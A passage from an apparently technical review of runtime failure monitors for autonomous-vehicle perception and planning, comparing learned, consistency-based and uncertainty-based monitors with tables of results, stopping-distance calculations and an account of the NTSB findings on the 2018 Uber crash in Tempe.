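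A defender could also say that a monitor trained on past failures has no examples of kinds of failure that haven't occurred yet. None of this contradicts Guérin and colleagues' main point about evaluation. Dario and colleagues accept that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, but note that engineers can use many detectors of unfamiliar inputs to look for errors, as long as they test them on that task. Ferreira and colleagues add that these tests should cover each kind of unfamiliar input separately, since a monitor may detect errors well on one kind and badly on another.

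*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different test for aircraft that find the runway by camera. The monitor checks whether the network's activations contain the features that its position estimate normally depends on. If those features are absent, the system discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. The paper calls inputs without these features "out of model scope", the same term that Guérin and colleagues use for inputs that the model gets wrong. The two definitions can give different results, because the activations may contain all the usual features when the estimate is wrong.

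### Does distance add anything to confidence?

A monitor can combine confidence with unfamiliarity. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this with a ResNet-18 that classified 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It measured unfamiliarity as the distance between an image's activations and the average for its predicted class, based on about 90 correctly classified images per class. A logistic regression, trained on another 1,000 images, combined this distance with the highest probability and the entropy.

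The table shows the AUROC for errors and the number of errors among the 5,000 and 8,000 test images that each score ranked most reliable.

| Score | AUROC | Errors in top 5,000 | Errors in top 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.923 | 8 | 98 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 98 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 |
| Highest probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 99 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 171 |

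Wrong answers tended to be farther from the average of their predicted class, but combining this distance with entropy gave a worse score than entropy alone. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the method of combination is partly to blame. Confident images mostly have an entropy close to zero, so they differ very little, and even a small contribution from the distance can change their order. This would explain why the combined score was furthest behind entropy among the most confident images and nearly matched it at an acceptance rate of 90%, with 286 errors against 281.

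Gogulapati also compared how many images each score could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%. The guarantee comes from separate labelled images. With 1,000 of them, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846, and the model was wrong on 15 of those (1.8%). The true error rate could be higher than in this sample, so the method calculates an upper limit, which was 4.03% in this case. The limits are conservative because they must hold with 95% confidence for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled images at once.

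On the test images, entropy accepted 84.8% with an error rate of 2.05%, and the combination of all three accepted 80.6% with an error rate of 2.21%. With only 250 labelled images, entropy still accepted 70.8%, but neither the distance nor the combination could meet the 5% target. By the same calculation, a threshold must accept at least 171 of the 250 images to qualify, and if it accepts exactly 171, every answer must be right. A score that ranks a few errors among its most trusted images therefore easily misses the target when labels are scarce.

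The experiment used one training run and a very simple distance that ignores correlations between neurons, so a Mahalanobis distance might have done better. The experiment also tested ShiftGuard only on clean images from the same source as the training data. A distance score is least useful on such images, because almost none of them are unfamiliar. The result is a reason not to add such a score to catch errors on familiar images, but it does not show whether the distance would help in fog or in a new city.

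## How do the three families compare in coverage and cost?

The three families rely on different evidence, so they detect different failures. They also require different resources, such as labelled failures, extra sensors and computing time.

### Which failures each family can detect

Each cell in this table shows whether the family can detect the failure in principle, followed by the experimental evidence. "Unproven" means the evidence is missing or doesn't distinguish this failure from others. The uncertainty column includes tests for unfamiliar inputs, which Rahman and colleagues also placed in that family.

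| Failure | Learning from past failures | Looking for inconsistent outputs | Estimating uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missed by one sensor | Yes. Shown, with many false alarms | Yes, if another sensor detects the object. Shown, but recall is unknown | Only if the model is unsure about that area. Mixed results |
| Object missed by every sensor | Yes, if the examples include similar misses. Unproven | Only if the car detected the object earlier. Unproven | Only if the model is unsure or the scene looks unfamiliar. Unproven |
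| Wrong class | Yes. Shown for image classifiers | Yes, if the class changes or another source disagrees. Shown in single cases | Yes, unless the model is confident. Shown for image classifiers |
| False detection | Yes. Shown for object detectors | Yes. Shown, but recall is low or unknown | Yes, because the box has a score. Shown for object detectors |
| Badly placed box | Yes. Shown for lane positions | Yes, if another source gives a different position. Tested in simulation, mixed with other faults | Yes. Shown for lane positions |
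| Slow sensor degradation | Only if the examples include it. Unproven | Yes, if another sensor still works. Little evidence | Yes, once the images look unusual. Shown for fixed amounts of blur and noise, with many false alarms |
| Error in an unfamiliar scene | Less reliably. In simulation, false alarms doubled | Yes, unless both sources fail. Shown for a deer in simulation | Yes, but familiar-looking errors get through and many alarms are false. Shown |

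Monitors that learn from past failures don't need a second source that has found the object, so they could detect a miss even when every sensor has missed the object. Yatbaz and colleagues probably tested TRIM on some objects that a camera would also have missed, but they didn't score these separately, so it is unclear whether TRIM detects these misses as well as it detects others.

Uncertainty estimates can reduce false detections. In their 2023 review, Yatbaz and colleagues describe a method by Miller and colleagues that uses Monte Carlo dropout to find and discard uncertain bounding boxes. The method improved the detector's results in scenes with kinds of objects it hadn't been trained on.

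A second sensor can't always check an object's class. Ferreira and colleagues point out that comparisons with other sensors work mainly for tasks that involve geometry, such as detecting objects or segmenting a scene. For example, a lidar can confirm the presence of a traffic sign, but not whether the speed limit on it is 50 or 80.

Slow degradation is hard to detect by comparing outputs across time. Suppose dirt builds up on a camera lens over an hour. At ten frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 images, each almost identical to the one before. The detector may gradually stop reporting distant pedestrians without ever contradicting its previous output. A comparison with lidar would find more and more disagreements, but the monitor would have to count them over several minutes to detect the trend.

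According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods that compare simple image statistics, such as brightness and noise, with those of normal images are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in weather or light, but poor at detecting subtler changes, such as a new kind of object.

### What each family costs

| Cost | Learning from past failures | Looking for inconsistent outputs | Estimating uncertainty |
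|---|---|---|---|
| Failure labels for training | Often thousands (3,040 failure frames for TRIM) | None for fixed rules | None for most scores |
| Extra sensors | None while driving | None across time, at least one for a comparison between sensors | None |
| Added computation per frame | Roughly 1 ms for TRIM | Under 5 ms for most tested methods, plus any second detector | Almost none for a single score, or one full run per ensemble member |
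| Access to the base model's internals | Yes for activations, no for outputs | No | Class probabilities at least, and more for dropout or activation distances |
| Delay before an alarm | Computing time only, or several frames with a sliding window | Computing time only between sensors, one or more frames across time | Computing time only |
| Upkeep after a model update | Find the new failures, retrain, choose a new threshold | Test the rules and time limits again | Choose a new threshold, and retrain the ensemble or record the activations again |

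The reduced need for labels applies only to training. Developers still need a fair number of labelled failures to measure the recall of a monitor from any of the three families. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 failures in a test, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

Rabiee and Biswas describe a trade-off between labels and computation. Uncertainty methods for neural networks are either slow or require changes to the network, while monitors that learn from failures need enough labelled failures before deployment.

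TRIM adds little computation. Its classifier takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and calculating the statistics takes less than a millisecond on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. A car's computer may be slower. The 2023 review rated monitors that predict a performance figure, such as mAP, as needing more computation than other kinds. TRIM predicts missed objects instead, but its speed suggests that a learned monitor can need little computation if it uses simple statistics.

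Running the base model several times takes much more computation. The detector in the sliding-window study by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub took 28 milliseconds per run. Five networks of that speed, run one after another, would take 140 milliseconds, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames a second. Fifty dropout runs would take 1.4 seconds. Running them in parallel would save time but require more hardware. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the extra runs may not suit systems with tight limits on time and power.

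Consistency rules are quick to check, but comparing two detectors also requires running the second one. The 2023 review counts low overhead as an advantage of this family because a car can compare sources it already has. But Yatbaz and colleagues note in the TRIM paper that adding sensors only for monitoring isn't always worth the cost in production vehicles.

Most consistency checks are fast, but those that use language models are slow. *Drive the Thoughts* reports that some of its judges were too slow to check every driving plan, apparently because they write out their reasoning first. It suggests checking only some plans, since consecutive ones overlap by several seconds. A perception monitor can safely skip fewer frames, because a pedestrian can step out between two checks.

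Sliding windows also delay detection. At ten frames a second, a ten-frame window covers one second, so a new failure may last several frames before it sets off an alarm.

### Tests on the same data

Ferreira and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluation methods differed too much and results conflicted too often to support definitive conclusions about how well the detection methods work. They cite an earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the original papers.

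The TRIM study compares a learned monitor with two alternatives on the same nuScenes frames. One uses the detector's highest confidence. The other measures how unfamiliar a frame is by averaging the squared distances between its activation statistics and those of the 50 most similar training frames without a failure.

| Alarm score | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
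| Distance to similar successes | 0.617 | 87% |
| Classifier with the same statistics, one frame | 0.679 | 83% |
| Best version of TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The distance score and the single-frame classifier use the same 3,200 numbers, so the 0.062 difference in AUROC comes from how they use those numbers. The distance score counts every departure from normal as a sign of failure, while the classifier can learn which departures tend to accompany a missed object.

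In Rabiee and Biswas's simulation, described earlier, the learned monitor likewise caught more errors than the uncertainty estimates, but it raised more false alarms than the ensemble.

*Drive the Thoughts* runs consistency monitors and an anomaly detector called SelfOracle on the same driving plans. Of 100 plans in one test, nine were unsafe, and two of those nine agreed with the model's stated reasoning. Even a perfect consistency monitor could therefore detect only seven of the nine. In the other two, the reasoning and the path were both wrong, which is the planning equivalent of a shared failure.

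### Do activations add anything to the outputs?

The most detailed recent comparison is *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a September 2026 preprint. It tests whether a monitor needs the base model's activations or can do as well with the outputs alone.

The first test uses LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around a car from its camera images. The error of a predicted lane is the average distance from points along its centre line and edges to the nearest points on the true line, averaged with the same measurement in the other direction. A frame counts as a failure if the average error over its lanes is more than half a metre.

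One study compared three kinds of monitor on 4,439 frames. The first is a novelty score, which measures how improbable a frame's activations are, given those of the training frames. The second is a small network that learns from past failures using the activations. The third also learns from past failures, but uses 167 numbers that describe the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and width. The table also includes a version that uses both the activations and the outputs.

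| Monitor | AUROC | Frames with an alarm | Average lane error in the other frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best novelty score | 0.729 | 15.9% | 47 cm |
| Learned from activations | 0.780 | 32.3% | 44 cm |
| Learned from outputs | 0.825 | 33.2% | 43 cm |
| Learned from both | 0.811 | 35.7% | 42 cm |

The monitor that used only outputs had the highest AUROC, but using it to reject a third of the frames reduced the average lane error only from 50 to 43 centimetres.

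Detectors trained on past failures again outperformed novelty detectors when both used the same activations. Their AUROC was 0.773 versus 0.729 with bird's-eye-view features, and 0.753 versus 0.679 with camera-image features. Including TRIM's result, failure labels improved AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07 in three comparisons.

A monitor can predict failures well from activations even if they contain nothing useful beyond what is in the outputs. The researchers therefore ran a test of added value:

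1. They trained a monitor on the outputs.
2. They trained the same kind of monitor again, with the activations added to its inputs.
3. They compared the two on the same frames.
4. To see how much the difference depended on which frames were in the test, they drew 2,000 random samples of those frames, keeping related frames together, and recalculated the difference each time.

Adding the activations changed AUROC by −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to +0.008). The interval includes zero, so the test shows neither a gain nor a loss. The score may have dropped because the 576 extra inputs made it easier for the network to learn accidental patterns. The researchers therefore also combined only the final scores of the two monitors, and AUROC rose by 0.007 (interval −0.002 to +0.015). When the system rejected the 20% of frames with the highest combined scores, the failure rate among the remaining frames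 was 32.8%, compared with 32.9% for the output monitor alone.

The activations could still contain extra information that gives a small gain. When the researchers repeated the first comparison with five random seeds, the interval reached +0.027.

The second test uses VAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. A frame counts as a failure if the path is on average more than two metres from the human driver's or leads to a collision that the human driver's path avoids. Every monitor in this table learned from past failures.

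| Information available to the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The car's motion and the driving command, such as "turn left" | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | 0.815 |
| The planner's activations | 0.844 |
| Motion, planned path and command | 0.900 |
| All of these | 0.890 |

A monitor using activations did better than one using only the planned path or only the car's motion, but not better than one using both. A study that compared activations with just one of these weaker monitors would therefore have concluded that activations were better. When failure was judged only by distance from the human driver's path, AUROC was 0.868 with activations, 0.924 with motion, path and command, and 0.917 with all of these inputs. Novelty scores based on image features or the bird's-eye view predicted planning failures little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.500 and 0.526).

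The researchers calculated the failure labels from the planned path, so a monitor that receives the path already has some of the information used to label it. They therefore also tried labels that depend partly on information the output monitor lacked. When failure was defined as a path coming within a metre of another road user, the activation monitor scored 0.705 and the output monitor 0.703. When it was defined as a path touching the edge of the road, the activation monitor scored 0.780, the output monitor 0.818, and a monitor using both inputs 0.802.

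Another result shows that a monitor can score well without detecting failures. A monitor that used only the driving command had an AUROC of 0.795 for errors in the car's final heading. The planner makes most of these errors in turns, so the monitor only had to detect that the car was turning. On sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance.

The audit covers only two models and uses small, simple monitors. Its lane test also excludes missing and invented lanes, because it counts only predicted lanes that match a real one. This limits how far its results apply to missed pedestrians. A missed pedestrian leaves less evidence in the output than a badly placed lane, so activations may be more useful for detecting that kind of error.

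The evidence from LFA, Keser and Knoll's attention-based monitor, is not enough to confirm this. LFA beat a monitor that used only confidence scores in all four of their tests, but those scores are only part of a detector's output, and the planning test shows that a comparison with partial information can be misleading. Another reason for caution is that a simple box count beat the trained monitors in one KITTI test.

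So a buyer who can't access a perception model's activations can still build a useful monitor for some failures. But none of these studies compares all three families on the same data. The audit doesn't test ensembles, or consistency checks between sensors or over time.

### Combining monitors

If different monitors catch different failures, using several should increase recall. The size of the gain depends on how much their alarms overlap.

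Suppose monitor A has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, monitor B has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the system raises an alarm if either monitor does. If their errors are independent, both monitors miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of failures, so their joint recall is 88%. Neither raises an alarm on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of failure-free frames, so their joint false-alarm rate is 28%.

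If B catches only failures that A also catches, recall stays at 70% and B can only add false alarms. The table applies these rates to 1,000 frames, 50 of which are failures.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| B alone | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Either, independent errors | 44 | 266 | 14% |
| Either, B catches only what A catches | 35 | 190 to 285 | 11% to 16% |
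| Both must agree, independent errors | 21 | 19 | 53% |

Requiring both monitors to agree removes most false alarms but misses more than half of the failures. Developers should compare any combination with a single monitor at a lower threshold. If A alone could reach 88% recall with a false-alarm rate of 28%, adding B would have no benefit.

Real monitors can overlap little in what they flag. Ramanagopal and colleagues used two consistency checks to flag cars missed by the detector RRC, and only 21% of the flagged cars set off both checks. But in the audit, combining the activation and output monitors gained almost nothing, presumably because both used much the same information.

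Some systems combine families. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe a system by Buerkle and colleagues that uses an autoencoder to check the sensor data and also tests whether the model's outputs are plausible over time and space. The survey gives no figures for how much the combination improved detection, and it describes finding the best combination as an open challenge.

### A measured combination

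Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, separately and together, on a detector that finds runways in images taken during an aircraft's approach. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the engineers designed for. The second raises an alarm if the image's brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is unusual compared with the training images. The third, a box monitor, checks whether the activations behind each reported runway fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

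The comparison uses three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the simple version for single images, safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it raises a false alarm. For example, a monitor that catches 40 errors in 1,000 images, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms has a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.010 and an availability cost of 0.095.

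These figures depend on how often the base model is wrong, so they are hard to compare between models. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, so a perfect monitor would have a safety gain of 0.202. Dividing the reported figures by the shares of wrong and right images gives recall and the false-alarm rate, respectively.

| Monitors | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
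|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Conditions and image statistics | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| Conditions and activations | 37% | 25% | 27% |
| Image statistics and activations | 35% | 25% | 26% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. The overlap was small. If the three had erred independently, they would have reached 51% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate, close to the measured 48% and 39%.

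A small overlap between monitors doesn't show that each one detects a different kind of error, because monitors that raise alarms at random are also independent of each other. Random alarms would be right 20% of the time in this test, and the monitors of operating conditions and image statistics were right barely more often. Together, the three monitors raised an alarm on 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while the same number of random alarms would have caught 41%. The activation monitor alone caught about twice as many errors as the same number of random alarms would have.

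When used to find errors, the check of operating conditions added mostly false alarms, but it can still be useful. Its alarm means that the aircraft is outside the conditions for which the engineers designed the detector, and they may want to reject the output there even if it is right.

The researchers then altered the test images with fog, blur, noise and brightness changes at three levels. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table gives recall and false-alarm rates, calculated in the same way, for five of the 15 conditions.

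| Change to the images | Detector wrong | Image statistics: recall | Image statistics: false alarms | Activations: recall | Activations: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

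Dario and colleagues describe the image-statistics monitor as effective against corrupted images, and accept its high rejection rate because such images are rare. The monitor reached 100% recall under medium defocus blur and heavy noise by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything can be reasonable under heavy noise, when the detector is wrong four times out of five. But in heavy fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. In light fog and medium frosted blur, the monitor did slightly worse than random alarms.

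The activation monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it raised an alarm on 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. It probably missed so many wrong outputs because it checks only the activations behind reported boxes, so it raises no alarm when noise makes the detector miss the runway entirely.

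## Do alarms make the whole system safer?

A monitor prevents an accident only if its alarm comes early enough and the car responds in a way that makes the situation safer. Recall and AUROC don't measure either condition.

### Delay and stopping distance

After the base model fails, the monitor takes time to raise an alarm, the software takes time to choose a fallback, and the brakes take time to respond. The car keeps its speed throughout this delay and then still has to brake. With a speed *v*, a total delay *t* and a braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is:

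*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead, and the detector misses her.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 20.7 m | Stops 4.3 m before her |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 27.7 m | Hits her at 22 km/h |
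| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 34.6 m | Hits her at 42 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 41.6 m | Hits her at 50 km/h |

The alarm is correct in every row, but it prevents the collision only in the first. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the car still collides at 25 km/h even with the half-second delay.

A needless stop can also cause a crash. Suppose a false alarm makes the car brake hard when there is no pedestrian, and another car is following one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she hits the first car at about 35 km/h.

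A milder first response can reduce both risks. Suppose the alarm comes at once, but the software spends a second checking it. If the car does nothing in that second, it hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² while the software checks, it stops after 23 metres, two metres short of her. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost only about 7 km/h.

The right fallback also depends on what is in the way. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. They consider a similar rule too cautious for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor can't tell the two apart, so the car relies on its perception model to do so. If the alarm is about that model, the car may lack the information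 it needs to choose a fallback.

The right fallback also depends on the cause of the failure. A backup sensor can help if a camera is defective. If the object belongs to none of the model's classes, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any fallback that depends on getting a better prediction.

### Errors that don't affect the drive

Many perception errors have no effect on safety. If a detector misses a parked car on the far side of the street, the planned path is no less safe, but missing a car in the lane ahead could be fatal. Researchers call an error task-relevant if it makes the planned path more dangerous. A monitor that raises an alarm only for such errors would avoid many needless stops, which are a bigger problem for a car in traffic than for Richter and Roy's cautious navigation robot.

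*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to trajectory prediction, the step after perception in which software forecasts where other road users will go. If the software expects an oncoming car to go straight, the forecast is wrong whether the car turns into the automated vehicle's path or away from it, but only the first error is dangerous.

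The monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises when a situation gets worse, for example because another vehicle comes too close. It works in three steps:

1. The prediction model draws *M* possible futures for a nearby road user, and the planner calculates the cost of each.
2. When the predicted moment arrives, the software calculates the cost of what the car now observes.
3. The monitor raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as all but the *n* highest predicted costs.

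If the predicted costs range from 1 to 4 and the observed cost is 9, the monitor raises an alarm. If the other car turns away and the observed cost is 0.5, it doesn't. The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already calculated the costs.

Farid and colleagues also derive limits on the error rates. They define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share *p* of the predicted distribution. The probability of a false alarm is then at most:

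Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(*M*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)^(*M* − *i*)

Here C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* futures from *M*. With *p* = 5% and *n* = 0, the formula gives 0.95^*M*, which falls below 5% once there are 59 futures. But the two limits always add up to 1, so the limit on missed anomalies is then about 95%, which is too high to be useful. Developers can therefore use the formula to control one kind of error but not both.

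To test the monitor, the researchers hand-labelled 2,568 prediction periods from 260 nuPlan scenarios and judged that 3.5% of the periods contained a harmful prediction error. The table shows each method at its best threshold on the same data.

| Alarm score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost against predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
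| Worst-case behaviour of the other vehicle | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Improbability of the observed movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last score, which measures how wrong the forecast was regardless of the consequences, did worst. Even for the best monitor, only about 28% of alarms would be right, because harmful errors are so rare.

The theoretical limits didn't fully hold in practice. When the researchers set the monitor to miss at most 5% of anomalies, it missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled harmful. The formula refers to the top 5% of predicted costs, but the best threshold in the test corresponded to roughly the top 35%, so a limit on missed statistical anomalies doesn't guarantee the same limit on missed dangerous errors.

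Farid and colleagues also ran the monitors on recorded human drives, none of which ended in a collision. The improbability score raised an alarm in 58.5% of prediction periods, compared with 5.4% to 6.4% for the cost-based monitor. But the cost-based monitor doesn't check the perception output, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian adds nothing to the observed cost and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

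### How much danger does a perception failure add?

Once another monitor has detected a perception failure, Antonante and colleagues' risk estimator compares the perceived scene with a plausible alternative, as described earlier. For each scene, a prediction network draws 1,000 possible futures, and the software calculates how dangerous each would be. The added risk is:

*R* = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

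*A* is the cost in the perceived scene, *B* is the cost in the alternative, and *θ* is a high percentile of *A*. *R* is therefore the probability that the alternative is dangerous when the perceived scene looks safe.

*A* and *B* are related because most of the scene is the same, but the software can only sample them separately. It therefore calculates the lowest value *R* could have under any relationship between them, with a margin for the limited number of samples, and raises an alarm if this value is above 0.9. With *θ* at the 95th percentile, an alarm requires about 94% of the alternative futures to be more dangerous than nearly all the perceived ones.

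*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* tests this on 100 hand-designed nuPlan scenarios with deliberate failures, such as missed road users, false detections and wrong speeds. Only 24 ended in a collision. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

| Method | Collisions with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
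| Added risk | 22 | 5 |
| Probability of a collision | 22 | 57 |
| Worst-case behaviour | 23 | 71 |

The worst-case method assumes that the two vehicles may steer towards each other, so it would have triggered a fallback in 94 of the 100 scenarios. The added-risk method had almost as high a recall, with far fewer false alarms.

The best result used the 99th percentile, where the stated guarantee doesn't seem to apply. With 1,000 samples, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, which puts the required percentile above 100, so the formula could never trigger an alarm. The software presumably used the highest sampled cost instead. About 15,000 samples would be enough for the formula to work.

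The first alarm came a median of 3.03 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 42 metres in that time, which is enough to stop even after another second's delay. But half the warnings were shorter, and the estimator never triggered a fallback, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions it would have prevented. The alternative scenes also came from the simulator's correct data, with small random errors added. A real monitor might detect only that something is missing, not where it is.

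### Choosing another path

The risk estimator took 0.29 seconds per run on average, mainly because of the prediction network. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a faster network, SPARQ, to evaluate plans and suggest safer ones. It can evaluate about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost four metres less in that time than during one run of the earlier estimator.

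To make training examples, the researchers took recorded nuPlan scenes and deleted a road user from most of them. A planner proposed paths for the incomplete scene, and a set of rules scored those paths in the complete one. Avoiding a collision counted most, followed by staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. SPARQ learned to predict whether a plan was safe, risky or critical. Its inputs were the incomplete scene, the missing road user's position and speed, and the planned path.

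In the test, SPARQ recognised 92% of the critical plans, and 72% of the plans it flagged as critical were critical. Three methods based on worst-case behaviour recognised 92% to 99%, but only 23% to 35% of their alarms were correct. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that such caution can lead a car to reject every available path and stop.

If the original plan is critical, SPARQ picks another from the same set. In one example, it chose to change lanes to the left around a vehicle that the detector had missed. It rejected the lane to the right because another vehicle was there. In another example, no plan was safe, so it chose to leave the road and pass the missed vehicle. These examples show why stopping isn't always the best fallback, but the paper only assesses the plans with the scoring rules and doesn't drive them. SPARQ also received the position of the missed road user, which a detector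 that missed the road user can't provide.

### Correcting errors during the drive

In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its own perception, so one error can affect everything that follows. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reports such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It used YOLO to detect that vehicle and LaneNet to find the lane.

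Their method doesn't wait for an alarm. It assumes that the perception output may be wrong and makes the car act on the most dangerous plausible explanation:

1. The perception models report the car's angle to the lane, its distance from the lane centre and its distance to the vehicle ahead.
2. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary from run to run, produces a set of true situations that could have led to this report.
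3. The software considers only situations from which the car can still stay safe, and selects the riskiest.
4. The controller steers and brakes as if that situation were real.

For example, if the perception output puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres but the set includes distances from 22 to 34 metres, the controller may act as if that vehicle were 22 metres away. The researchers can prove that the car stays safe if the true situation is always in the set and an action that keeps the car safe in the riskiest situation also keeps it safe in all the others.

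The 54 test scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 ended safely when the car had perfect information from the simulator, but only the nine in clear weather did when it relied on the perception models alone. In the other 45, which had fog and rain, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction prevented this in 33 of those 45 scenarios (73%).

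In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true situation was sometimes outside the set. The controller could then respond as if the situation were less dangerous than it was. On separate test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, ten consecutive sets would all contain it only about 40% of the time, so the proof would rarely cover a whole drive.

The controller also seems to have mattered. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one of the three controllers, 12 with another and only six with the third. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the incomplete sets, but the same kind of error may be less harmful with a controller that reacts differently.

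In the scenarios the correction rescued, the car took an average of only 2.8% longer than with perfect information. However, the researchers trained the Bayesian network on the same three road shapes, and the task involved only one vehicle ahead. The results don't show whether such caution would work at a busy junction, where the safest response to one possible pedestrian may put the car in another vehicle's path.

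### The Uber crash in Tempe

Crash investigations provide evidence from public roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which the pedestrian was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

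| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
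| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would normally travel along its lane. As a result, it didn't recognise that she was crossing the road until she was in the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for one second. This pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no warning sounded when the pause began. Uber told investigators it had introduced the pause because it was concerned about false alarms.

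When the pause began, braking within the software's limits could no longer have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres. Full braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would have fallen only to about 56 km/h.

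An alarm based on the changing classes could have come earlier. About 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was some 72 metres away, the changes would already have broken Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule that an object must keep its class. The car would have needed about 62 metres to stop, even with another second of delay and Uber's limits on braking. But this calculation leaves out false alarms. If harmless objects often changed class too, the car would have braked for many of them.

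The fallback was a human operator, who wasn't watching the road. She looked up about one second before impact, began steering 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

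Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a reconstructed event, and it doesn't show how often the new software brakes unnecessarily.

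### Tesla's check for degraded cameras

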